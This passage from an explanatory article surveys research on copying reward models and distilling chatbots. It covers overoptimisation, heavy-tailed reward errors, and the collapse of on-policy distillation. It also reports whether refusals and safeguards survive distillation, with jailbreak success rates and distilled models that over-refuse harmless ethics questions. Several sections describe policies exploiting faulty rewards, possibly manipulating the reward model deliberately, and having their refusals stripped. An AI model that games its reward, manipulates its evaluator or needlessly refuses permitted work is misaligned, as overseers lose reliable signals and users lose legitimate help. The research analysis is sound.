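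The difference comes from what one training step does to other answers. To make the analysis tractable, they hold fixed the hidden representation $h$, the list of numbers that the model computes from a text. When an explicit reward model learns that $y^+$ is better than $y^-$, the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = c\; h(\bar x,\bar y) \cdot \big(h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big)$$

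where $c$ is a positive number. The score rises if the representation of $\bar y$ is closer in direction to that of the preferred answer than to that of the rejected one. Representations tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually gains too, even if the two have no words in common.

The update for an implicit reward model also depends on which tokens the answers share. An update on one answer carries over to other answers through the tokens they have in common. It can have the opposite effect where another answer uses a different token that would fit equally well in the same place. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so making one wording more likely takes probability away from its synonyms.

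Suppose a model can answer a question with one of four words, and training teaches it to prefer "Yes" to "No".

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.33 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |
| Never | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.33 |

"Sure" means much the same as "Yes", but its reward has fallen to equal that of "Never". Razin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever answers are one token long and the representations stay fixed. However long training lasts, an implicit reward model's accuracy in ranking pairs of answers that weren't in its training data is no better than chance (0.5). An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations put answers with similar meanings close together.

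With longer answers, implicit reward models can do worse than chance. In one experiment, the team asked models whether they agreed with various statements, and wrote four answers that agreed (preferred) and four that disagreed (rejected). They used these answers to train explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time because they had learned to prefer the particular sentences they had seen.

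The effect is smaller with realistic data and sometimes reverses. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, once on UltraFeedback and once on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. They tested the reward models on new examples similar to the training data, on examples that differed more in wording than in subject, and on different subjects.

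| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same kind of examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | same kind of examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

For UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 changed the wording by paraphrasing the answers or translating them into French or Spanish. Implicit reward models did better than explicit ones when chat-trained models had to judge mathematics and code, and the paper leaves the reason for future work. Explicit reward models also lost nearly nine points on paraphrases and translations, so a separate output reduces a reward model's sensitivity to wording but doesn't remove it. The copies of the toxicity reward also had a separate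 output, but their scores for the Wikipedia notice fell by more than half.

The team ruled out a popular alternative explanation, that implicit reward models are worse judges because they must also learn to write good answers. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, because these are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward models were right 99.3% of the time and the explicit ones 98.0%, although the implicit ones couldn't produce a single correct route. This is possible because a log ratio measures only how much more likely an answer has become, so it can be high for an answer whose probability is still tiny.

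Razin and colleagues trained their implicit reward models on comparisons, whereas a chatbot's log ratios may come from reinforcement learning, so their result isn't a direct test of reading a reward off a chatbot. If reinforcement learning reached the exact best policy, every log ratio would be right, including those for paraphrases. In practice, synonyms that the policy rarely sampled in training could get rewards that are too low. A copyist can probably reduce this problem by fitting an explicit reward model to the policy's answers, as Beigi and colleagues do. The new model may then treat paraphrases alike, though it still learns only from wordings that one of the two models produced.

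### From one value to many

Toxicity is easy to recover because it shows in the words themselves, and a language model's representations already separate toxic text from other text well enough for a linear layer to tell them apart. When toxicity is the only value in the reward, it also doesn't have to be weighed against anything else, so a copyist only has to learn roughly where the boundary between toxic and non-toxic text lies. A general-purpose reward also contains trade-offs, such as how much helpfulness justifies a small risk of harm. Those depend on how much higher one response scores than another, which a max-margin loss does not fully determine.

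A copyist can also learn about a reward only where training on it changed the model's behaviour. In the toy case, 30% of the completions before training were toxic, so the contrast with the trained policy was obvious. Suppose a reward penalises dishonesty just as heavily, but only one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers is dishonest. With 50,000 answers from the policy and 200,000 from the reference model, the copyist would have only about 200 dishonest answers. The recovered reward could give almost no weight to honesty and still tell the two models apart about as well. Training a policy on that reward would then do little to keep it honest if dishonest answers scored well on something else.

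So success with toxicity doesn't show that a many-sided reward can be recovered. Beigi and colleagues provide better evidence, since their original reward models judge general quality and the recovered rewards put 84% to 88% of pairs in the right order. ArmoRM-8B, which combines separate scores for several objectives, has the worst figures in every column of their results. This is consistent with many-sided rewards being harder to recover, but it is a single case, and the policy may have learned less from ArmoRM-8B than from the others. An overall correlation also doesn't show which objectives the copy missed. One way to find out would be to build an original reward with known weights on several qualities, including one that the reference model already satisfies, and check whether the recovered reward has the same weights.

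## Training a model on an approximate copy

People who copy a reward model usually want to train a policy on the copy. In the toxicity experiments of Joselowitz and colleagues, a recovered reward trained a small policy about as well as the original did, but toxicity is an easy value to copy. With a more general reward, the policy may learn to give answers that the copy overrates, or it may learn very little because the copy gives its answers nearly the same score.

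### How optimisation magnifies a copy's errors

A copy's score for an answer is the original's score plus an error. Even if these errors average zero over everything the reference model writes, they will be positive on average among the answers the copy scores highest, because a positive error raises an answer's score.

Take an original whose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a copy with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the copyist uses the copy to pick the best of 16 answers, the winner scores 1.97 on average, of which 1.58 is the original's score and 0.39 is error. With 1,000 candidates, the winner scores 3.62 and the error makes up 0.72 of that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the original's scores $X$ and the errors $Z$ are independent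 and normal, with means of zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The real gain is always 1/1.25, or 80%, of the gain the copy shows. Errors like these make selection less effective, but choosing from more candidates still produces better answers.

The original's score falls only if the copy's errors are worse among unusual answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw, and the copy scores such answers at 6 while the original scores them at −1.

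| Candidates | Chance that at least one is flawed | Winner's average score, copy | Winner's average score, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.13 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6.00 | −1.00 |

As the number of candidates grows, the copy's scores improve steadily, but the original's score peaks at around 100 candidates and then falls below zero, the average for an answer picked at random. A copyist who watched only the copy's scores would miss this decline, which is known as overoptimisation.

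Reinforcement learning reaches the same result gradually. Each round of training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that the copy overrates. The next batch contains more of these answers and their variants, so the policy can find ones that the copy overrates even more. Answers that the copy underrates become rarer and drop out of the data. The policy also moves away from the answers used to fit the copy, which increases $K$ and so weakens the earlier bound on regret.

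A change of policy can raise even a good copy's score while lowering the original's. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that such a change exists unless the copy ranks all policies in the same order as the original or gives them all the same score. The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a change.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how soon training finds one. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of these labels for testing and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

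The study was about reward models in general, but its procedure is also a way to extract one. The smaller models were trained only on the original's labels, not on the human judgements behind it. Conditions were better than an outsider could expect, because the copies came from the same GPT-3 family as the original, the labels had no noise, and the pairs consisted of answers from the policy under study. An outsider's copy might go wrong sooner.

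The team then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each copy and scored the results with the original. They used best-of-$N$ sampling, with $N$ up to 60,000, and PPO without a KL penalty. Under both methods the copy's score kept rising, while the original's score rose, levelled off and then fell.

One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 candidates, a copy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge". Out of 100, its top answer was a description of a tornado. The copy scored the sponge at 0.23 and the tornado at 0.90, while the original scored them at 0.48 and −0.34. Out of 30,000, the copy's top answer was about potholes, which the original scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the original also scored some strange answers highly, and a better copy would have reproduced those scores. Results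 for a single question vary erratically, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

### The curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measure how far the policy has moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. They found that the average gain in the original's score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

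The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how quickly the score rises, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the losses build up. Both depend on the method and the copy. The team attributes most of $\beta$ to the copy's failures on unfamiliar answers, and thinks $\alpha$ is lower than the copy's own slope mainly because of ordinary noise, as in the 80% example.

For best-of-$N$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, and the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives the distance, $\alpha/2\beta$, as the height.) The paper plots the coefficients without listing them, so the table uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ as round numbers for illustration.

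| Candidates $N$ | Distance $d$ | Gain in the original's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 (the peak) |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen candidates already give 90% of the highest possible gain. If a better copy halved $\beta$, the peak gain would double, but reaching it would take about 24 million candidates. With 16 candidates, the better copy would give only about a quarter more gain than the worse one.

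For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak gain is 1.36, at a distance of 2.7 or a KL divergence of 7.4. The gain falls to zero at a KL divergence of 55. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-$N$ sampling does for the same improvement, so the distances for the two methods are not comparable. The methods look more alike when the gain is plotted against the copy's score instead, and reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

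The team chose the form of the best-of-$N$ curve from data with at most 1,000 candidates, and the curve then predicted the results well for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at the start, which can't be right, but the team kept it because the alternatives fitted worse.

Larger copies did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for copies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the copies grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, although copies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. Going over the same data again helped very little. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

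### What later studies changed

Later evidence supports the rise and fall. Aouad and colleagues report that it also appears when a policy learns directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. In their own experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter original, they found the missing rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons.

The effect of the policy's size is less settled. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the original's score peaked at almost the same distance for both. The larger policy had less to gain, but it didn't exploit the copy more than the smaller one did. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites this result alongside two others. In one, which trained models directly on comparisons, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. In the other, more capable agents often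 exploited a faulty reward more, earning a higher score on it and a lower true reward. These studies used different training methods and kinds of faulty reward, so they don't show what a much stronger policy would do to a copied reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold if a policy becomes capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

### When the errors have heavy tails

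The KL penalty is supposed to keep a policy close to answers that its reward model can judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if extreme errors are not rare enough. They write the reward used in training as the true value plus an error $X$, and call the error heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

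Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed because this chance shrinks faster.

Heavy tails matter because a policy can raise its average score with a few enormously overrated answers. If an error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.08. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 tries, it still gains at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. By contrast, shifting a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 up by 10 requires a KL divergence of 50.

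With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, even though their answers are no better than the reference model's. The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. This failure also requires a reward with no upper limit, so capping the copy's scores prevents it.

The same paper also gives conditions under which overoptimisation doesn't happen. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes the best policy's true value arbitrarily high. But Kwa and colleagues think the independence condition usually fails in practice. For example, a copy that overrates long answers violates the condition if length also makes answers worse.

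They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on thousands of texts. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. So the two models showed no sign of heavy tails, although the tests measured their scores, not their errors. Someone who copies a reward model that returns numerical scores can measure the copy's error directly by subtracting the original's score from the copy's.

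### Scores that are too close together

A policy can also learn too little from a copy. Training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently writes, even if it ranks those answers well. A copy's scores might range from 0 to 10 across all kinds of text but only from 7.0 to 7.1 across everything one policy writes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures the spread by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It proves that as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the scores are ten times closer together, the variance is 100 times smaller and this minimum time is about 4.6 times longer. The actual delay may be greater.

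The paper's main experiment is another extraction, with the open reward model ArmoRM as the original. The team used ArmoRM to relabel pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained five copies on its labels, replacing different shares of those pairs with pairs generated by the policy they planned to train, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They also made a reward that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but with the scores closer together. The table shows three of the five copies, with all rewards on the same overall scale.

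| Reward | Variance on the policy's answers | Correct order, policy's answers | Correct order, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Copy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Copy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward ranked every pair correctly, but it raised ArmoRM's score much more slowly than less accurate copies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one copy raised the score more than ArmoRM itself did. After one pass, the gain in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward's variance and −0.40 with its accuracy averaged over both kinds of pair. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only seven rewards, and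 the negative one is largely due to the squeezed reward, which the team built to be accurate and slow.

A less accurate copy can train a better policy, at least for a while, because the policy improves faster. But with a copy, the original's score levels off sooner and may then fall. A wide spread of scores isn't enough either. In a second experiment, with public reward models, the one with the widest spread for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest rise in ArmoRM's score. Speed doesn't matter in best-of-$N$ sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

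The choice of which answers to query when copying a reward model affects how useful the copy is for training. Of the three copies, the one trained on none of the policy's answers was the most accurate on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the policy's own answers. In these experiments, copies like that worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation.

A copy's scores can also bunch together because of how the copyist trains it. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which a critic network learns to score a teacher's answers above a student's, and the student then trains on those scores with GRPO. The critic isn't a copy of any reward model, but it learns with the Bradley-Terry loss, and its only information about the teacher is text.

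They prove that, for a given average score of the student's answers, this loss is lowest when all those answers score the same. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers score 1 and −1, the average loss is 0.18. If both student answers score 0, it falls to 0.13. The critic can therefore improve at its task while losing the ability to rank the student's answers. The contrast that Beigi and colleagues used to recover rewards has a similar form, so their rewards could have the same problem.

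GRPO's rescaling within each group amplifies the effect of small errors in the critic's scores, because scores of 0.51 and 0.49 for two answers affect training as much as scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If the critic's scores can be off by 0.03, the first pair may well be in the wrong order, and the student learns from that mistake as strongly as it would from a pair with a wide gap.

In a full training run with GPT-5 as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, about 8.5% of groups had a spread below 0.15 times the overall spread of scores, and about 15% were below 0.25 times. These shares hardly changed during the run. The remedy adds a second term to the critic's loss that pulls each group's scores towards a bell-shaped spread. This cut both shares to under 2%, and the groups that remained consisted of eight identical answers. Cui, Zhu and colleagues report that the remedy produced better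 students. It calls for caution when copying a reward model, because the original may score some answers almost equally. Forcing a spread would then teach the policy differences that aren't in the original's scores.

### Light optimisation and other remedies

The simplest way to limit the damage is to optimise less. In the worked example, choosing among 16 candidates gave most of the possible gain, and developers commonly run reinforcement learning for only a few passes through the prompts. At that level, training on an imperfect copy usually improves the policy's score from the original, though by less than training on the original could. The copy's own score doesn't show when to stop, so the copyist has to get the original to score some of the new answers or rely on a rule of thumb for how far the policy may move.

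Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty worked like stopping training early. Whatever the penalty, the original's score depended only on how far the policy had moved. At any given distance, the penalty widened the gap between the two scores by raising the copy's without measurably raising the original's. They caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. Together with the proof about heavy tails, it suggests that a penalty can limit how far a policy moves but can't improve its answers at a given distance.

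To reduce the errors themselves, the copyist can train an ensemble of several copies on the same replies, perhaps with different starting points or base models, and use their average score or, more cautiously, their lowest. If the errors are independent, averaging five copies cuts the error variance in the first example from 0.25 to 0.05, and the real share of the gain rises from 80% to 95%. Taking the lowest score also guards against an answer that only one copy overrates. Aouad and colleagues cite three studies in which ensembles or similarly pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* suggests that combining several reward models also makes it less likely that all the scores bunch together.

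An ensemble of copies needs no extra queries, but it can't correct an error that all its members share. Copies trained on the same replies all lack information about the same kinds of prompt. If they also share a base model, they tend to generalize to those prompts in the same way.

The most direct remedy is to ask the original again. As the policy changes, the copyist has the original score its new answers, including those that the copy overrates, and retrains the copy on the results. Gao and colleagues work out what this should achieve if the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh copy for each:

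$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the earlier values of $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 2.7$, the gain is 1.36 with one copy, 2.30 with two, 2.85 with three and 3.24 with four. Each extra round helps less than the one before. These diminishing gains come from a calculation that assumes the coefficients stay the same from round to round, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) presents them as a finding. Gao and colleagues left it to others to test them by experiment.

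In *ROBOALIGN-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a model that predicts videos of robots at work. The original reward model was a judge with 8 billion parameters that scored each video on six qualities, such as whether the robot followed its instructions, for a total of up to 10. It was too slow to use throughout training, so they trained a copy with 98 million parameters to predict its scores with less than a tenth of the computing. While training the video model, they repeatedly had the judge score new videos and used those scores to update the copy. The finished model's videos scored 8.52, compared with 8.09 when they trained the copy only once.

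The judge that supplied the training scores also did this final scoring. That makes it the right test of how much reward a copy loses by the original's scores, though a weak test of whether the videos were better. Wu and colleagues don't report training on the judge directly, so it is unknown how much reward the updated copy still loses. The updated copy presumably also learned from more scored videos, which could explain part of its advantage. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to language.

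Querying the original again also requires continued access to it. A copyist who collects one large batch of replies and then loses the accounts can still train an ensemble or stop training early, but can't find out how the original would score the policy's new answers.

### A faithful signal that is itself flawed

These remedies deal with differences between the copy and the original. They don't help if the original judges the policy's answers badly, and a recent experiment shows how far this can go. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, trained small students to solve mathematics problems with a teacher model's token probabilities as the reward. The student writes an answer, and for each token $y_t$ that follows the text $h_t$, training uses the signal

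$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid h_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. Tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does become more common. The signal comes straight from the teacher, so there is no copying error.

This worked well when the teacher was the same small model as the student but with extra reinforcement learning. The student's accuracy on competition problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. The result was very different when the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was the untuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

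| Model | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose, but nearly every answer ran until it reached the length limit. The problem was not visible in the training loss, which settled as smoothly as in the successful run. The student had also learned the teacher's preferences very thoroughly. The team compared the tenth of the untrained student's answers that the teacher's signal favoured most with the tenth it favoured least. Training had shifted the student towards the first group by about 26 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.07 in the successful run.

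The teacher almost never writes endless, repetitive text, but its signal favoured such text when the student wrote it. One likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared several times, both models assign it a high probability of appearing again, so the signal is close to zero, whereas it is negative for most other text. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that a teacher's probabilities tended to favour incorrect attempts over correct ones. Larger teachers from the same family, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, led to a similar failure.

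Two changes helped without altering the teacher. When the team excluded answers that hit the length limit from training, average accuracy on four competitions rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though this left only about a tenth of the answers to train on. The gains with the larger teachers were 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points. Starting instead from a student already trained on worked solutions avoided the collapse and gave 16.4% accuracy, partly because that student was better to begin with.

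The experiments used small models and only mathematics, and a reward model that scores whole answers might not favour repetition in this way. But any copy of a signal like this one would also teach the student to repeat itself, and a closer copy would do so more reliably. The flaw was already visible when the team sorted the untrained student's answers by the teacher's signal. The top tenth were mostly wrong, and unusually long and repetitive. Anyone about to train on a copied reward can run the same check by reading the answers it scores highest.

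## Whether alignment survives copying

A copied policy can earn nearly the same average reward from the original reward model as the original policy does and still be unsafe, because the prompts where safety matters most are rare and hardly affect the average.

### Four things a copy might keep

"Alignment" covers several kinds of behaviour, and some are much easier to copy from answers than others.

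- **Refusals on familiar requests.** A chatbot tends to turn down a plain request for a nerve agent recipe in much the same way each time, so a copyist who keeps such replies can probably teach the pattern with few examples.
- **Trade-offs in ordinary cases.** Someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the chatbot has to decide how much to say and how strongly to warn. These choices show up only as differences of emphasis across many answers.
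- **Conduct in untested cases.** A chatbot that is repairing a website comes across an administrator's password. If the copyist never tried anything similar, the copy's behaviour depends on how its base model generalises.
- **Safeguards outside the model.** Many developers run classifiers, separate models that read prompts and answers and block some of them. A copyist who imitates the answers doesn't get the classifier.

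A copyist could keep the blocked replies and train the copy to refuse the same prompts. But the refusals would then come from the copy itself, so if a prompt got around them, no second check would block the reply.

### Anthropic's claim about lost safeguards

In its February post, Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, and then, more cautiously, that they are "unlikely to retain" the protections that American companies build against uses such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. It adds that the danger multiplies if the distiller releases the model openly. The post contains no safety measurements of a distilled model.

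The prediction is reasonable given what Anthropic alleges. Classifiers don't transfer, for the reason above. The campaigns mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, and Claude has little reason to refuse requests such as fixing a spreadsheet, so the harvested answers would contain few refusals for a copy to learn from.

A lab can also deliberately leave out safeguards by deleting every refusal from its data. Or it can keep some of the teacher's behavior and replace the rest. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to teach its models a kind of caution that DeepSeek had chosen.

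A student model may comply with harmful requests because copying failed, even though its training data was full of refusals, or because somebody removed the refusals from the data. The training data would show which had happened, but outsiders don't have it.

### Tests of the accused companies' models

Outsiders can test the finished models, with mixed results. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but adversarial prompts succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. In 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, found that an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models.

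The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. In one of 10 attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network with no active defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

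CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), a company Anthropic accused in September. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even under public jailbreaks. It refused none of 10 tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

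These results fit Anthropic's prediction, but they are weak evidence that distillation is the cause. In at least one case, the dates rule out the alleged campaign as the cause. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu's campaign ran for 17 days in June and July. If those days were consecutive, it began no earlier than 15 June, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Earlier distillation could still have affected the model, and the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that it took place. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 came from distillation.

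CAISI's comparison also mixes the effects of training with those of external classifiers. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with any classifiers switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. This fairly represents what users of each model can do, but some of the gap may come from the classifiers rather than from what the models learned. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 with its provider's filter on and, from the released weights, without it. These tests don't isolate the filter's effect, because reasoning was on in the first set-up and off in the second.

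None of these evaluations covers MiniMax, the third company in Anthropic's February post. They also don't include a version of the same model trained without the distilled data, which would be needed to show that distillation caused the weak safeguards. A laboratory that spends little on safety training would produce a model with weak safeguards whether or not it had copied anyone. Even a faithfully copied refusal offers limited protection, because the three companies' models are open-weight and, as CAISI points out, people who run such a model themselves can remove its refusals.

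### Copying a teacher's reasoning

Controlled experiments can give better evidence about the cause. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares small open models distilled from stronger reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same kind. The table gives averages for the distilled models and their baselines.

| Measure | Baseline | Distilled |
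|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Toxicity, told to avoid it | 13.46% | 13.77% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Stereotyped answers, jailbreak that names no group | 1.82% | 8.75% |
| Correct verdicts on short ethics questions | 59.14% | 52.49% |
| Refusals of those ethics questions | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Private details leaked, direct request | 86.30% | 81.47% |
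| Private details leaked, after examples of leaking | 96.53% | 49.70% |
| Private details leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.36% | 5.12% |

In the distilled models, toxicity barely changed, stereotyping at least doubled, and privacy improved. The models also refused about a third of harmless ethics questions on average, which may have the same source as the privacy improvement, since a model that refuses more will also leak less. But they didn't refuse more in general. When asked about events after their training data ended, where declining to answer is often right, they refused only 8% of the time, compared with 25% for the baselines. On a set of adversarial prompts, their safety score fell from 80% to 20%, so they went along with about four in five attacks on average.

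It isn't clear how much of this is lost alignment. Kini and colleagues don't show that each distilled model started from the model it is compared with. If one started from a base model with no safety training, the gap would reflect alignment it never had. They also compare the distilled models with baselines rather than with their teachers, so the extra stereotyping could have come from a teacher or from the training itself.

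They suggest that such failures follow from how far a model drifts from its baseline, measured by KL divergence. This explanation fits their worst case, supervised training on reasoning traces, which produced the largest drift and a toxicity of 41.93%. It fits distillation less well, because on neutral toxicity prompts the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had drifted slightly further than the one trained with GRPO (357 against 346) but had lower average toxicity (20.28% against 31.37%).

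### Losing refusals to harmless data

A student model that already refuses harmful requests can stop refusing them after training on harmless data. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three aligned teachers with 7 to 9 billion parameters into aligned students from the same families with 2 to 3 billion. They trained the students on about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Half of the training loss came from those answers and half from the teacher's probabilities.

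They tried two formats for the training text. The chat format includes the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, and the plain format omits them. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests on two standard tests. The third column is for students trained on the reference answers in the chat format, without a teacher.

| Student and test | Before | No teacher, chat format | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat format |
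|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

In half of these rows, training in the chat format without a teacher did slightly more damage than distillation in the same format. Much of the damage therefore comes from further training of any kind, although the teacher seems to have added to it for Llama. The teachers were also aligned, but the instructions were harmless, so the teachers had no reason to refuse and the data contained no refusals.

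Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but their figures only partly support this. Llama's rate on HarmBench stayed between 11% and 13% when just one model used the chat format, regardless of which one. It reached 29.8% when neither did and 39.8% when both did. The damage on this test appeared when the formats matched, perhaps because the student then learned more from the teacher.

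### Copying refusals on purpose

Including the teacher's refusals in the training data, the obvious remedy, can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in 10 languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open models on its replies. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts.

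| Student | Unsafe before | After all the teacher's replies | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
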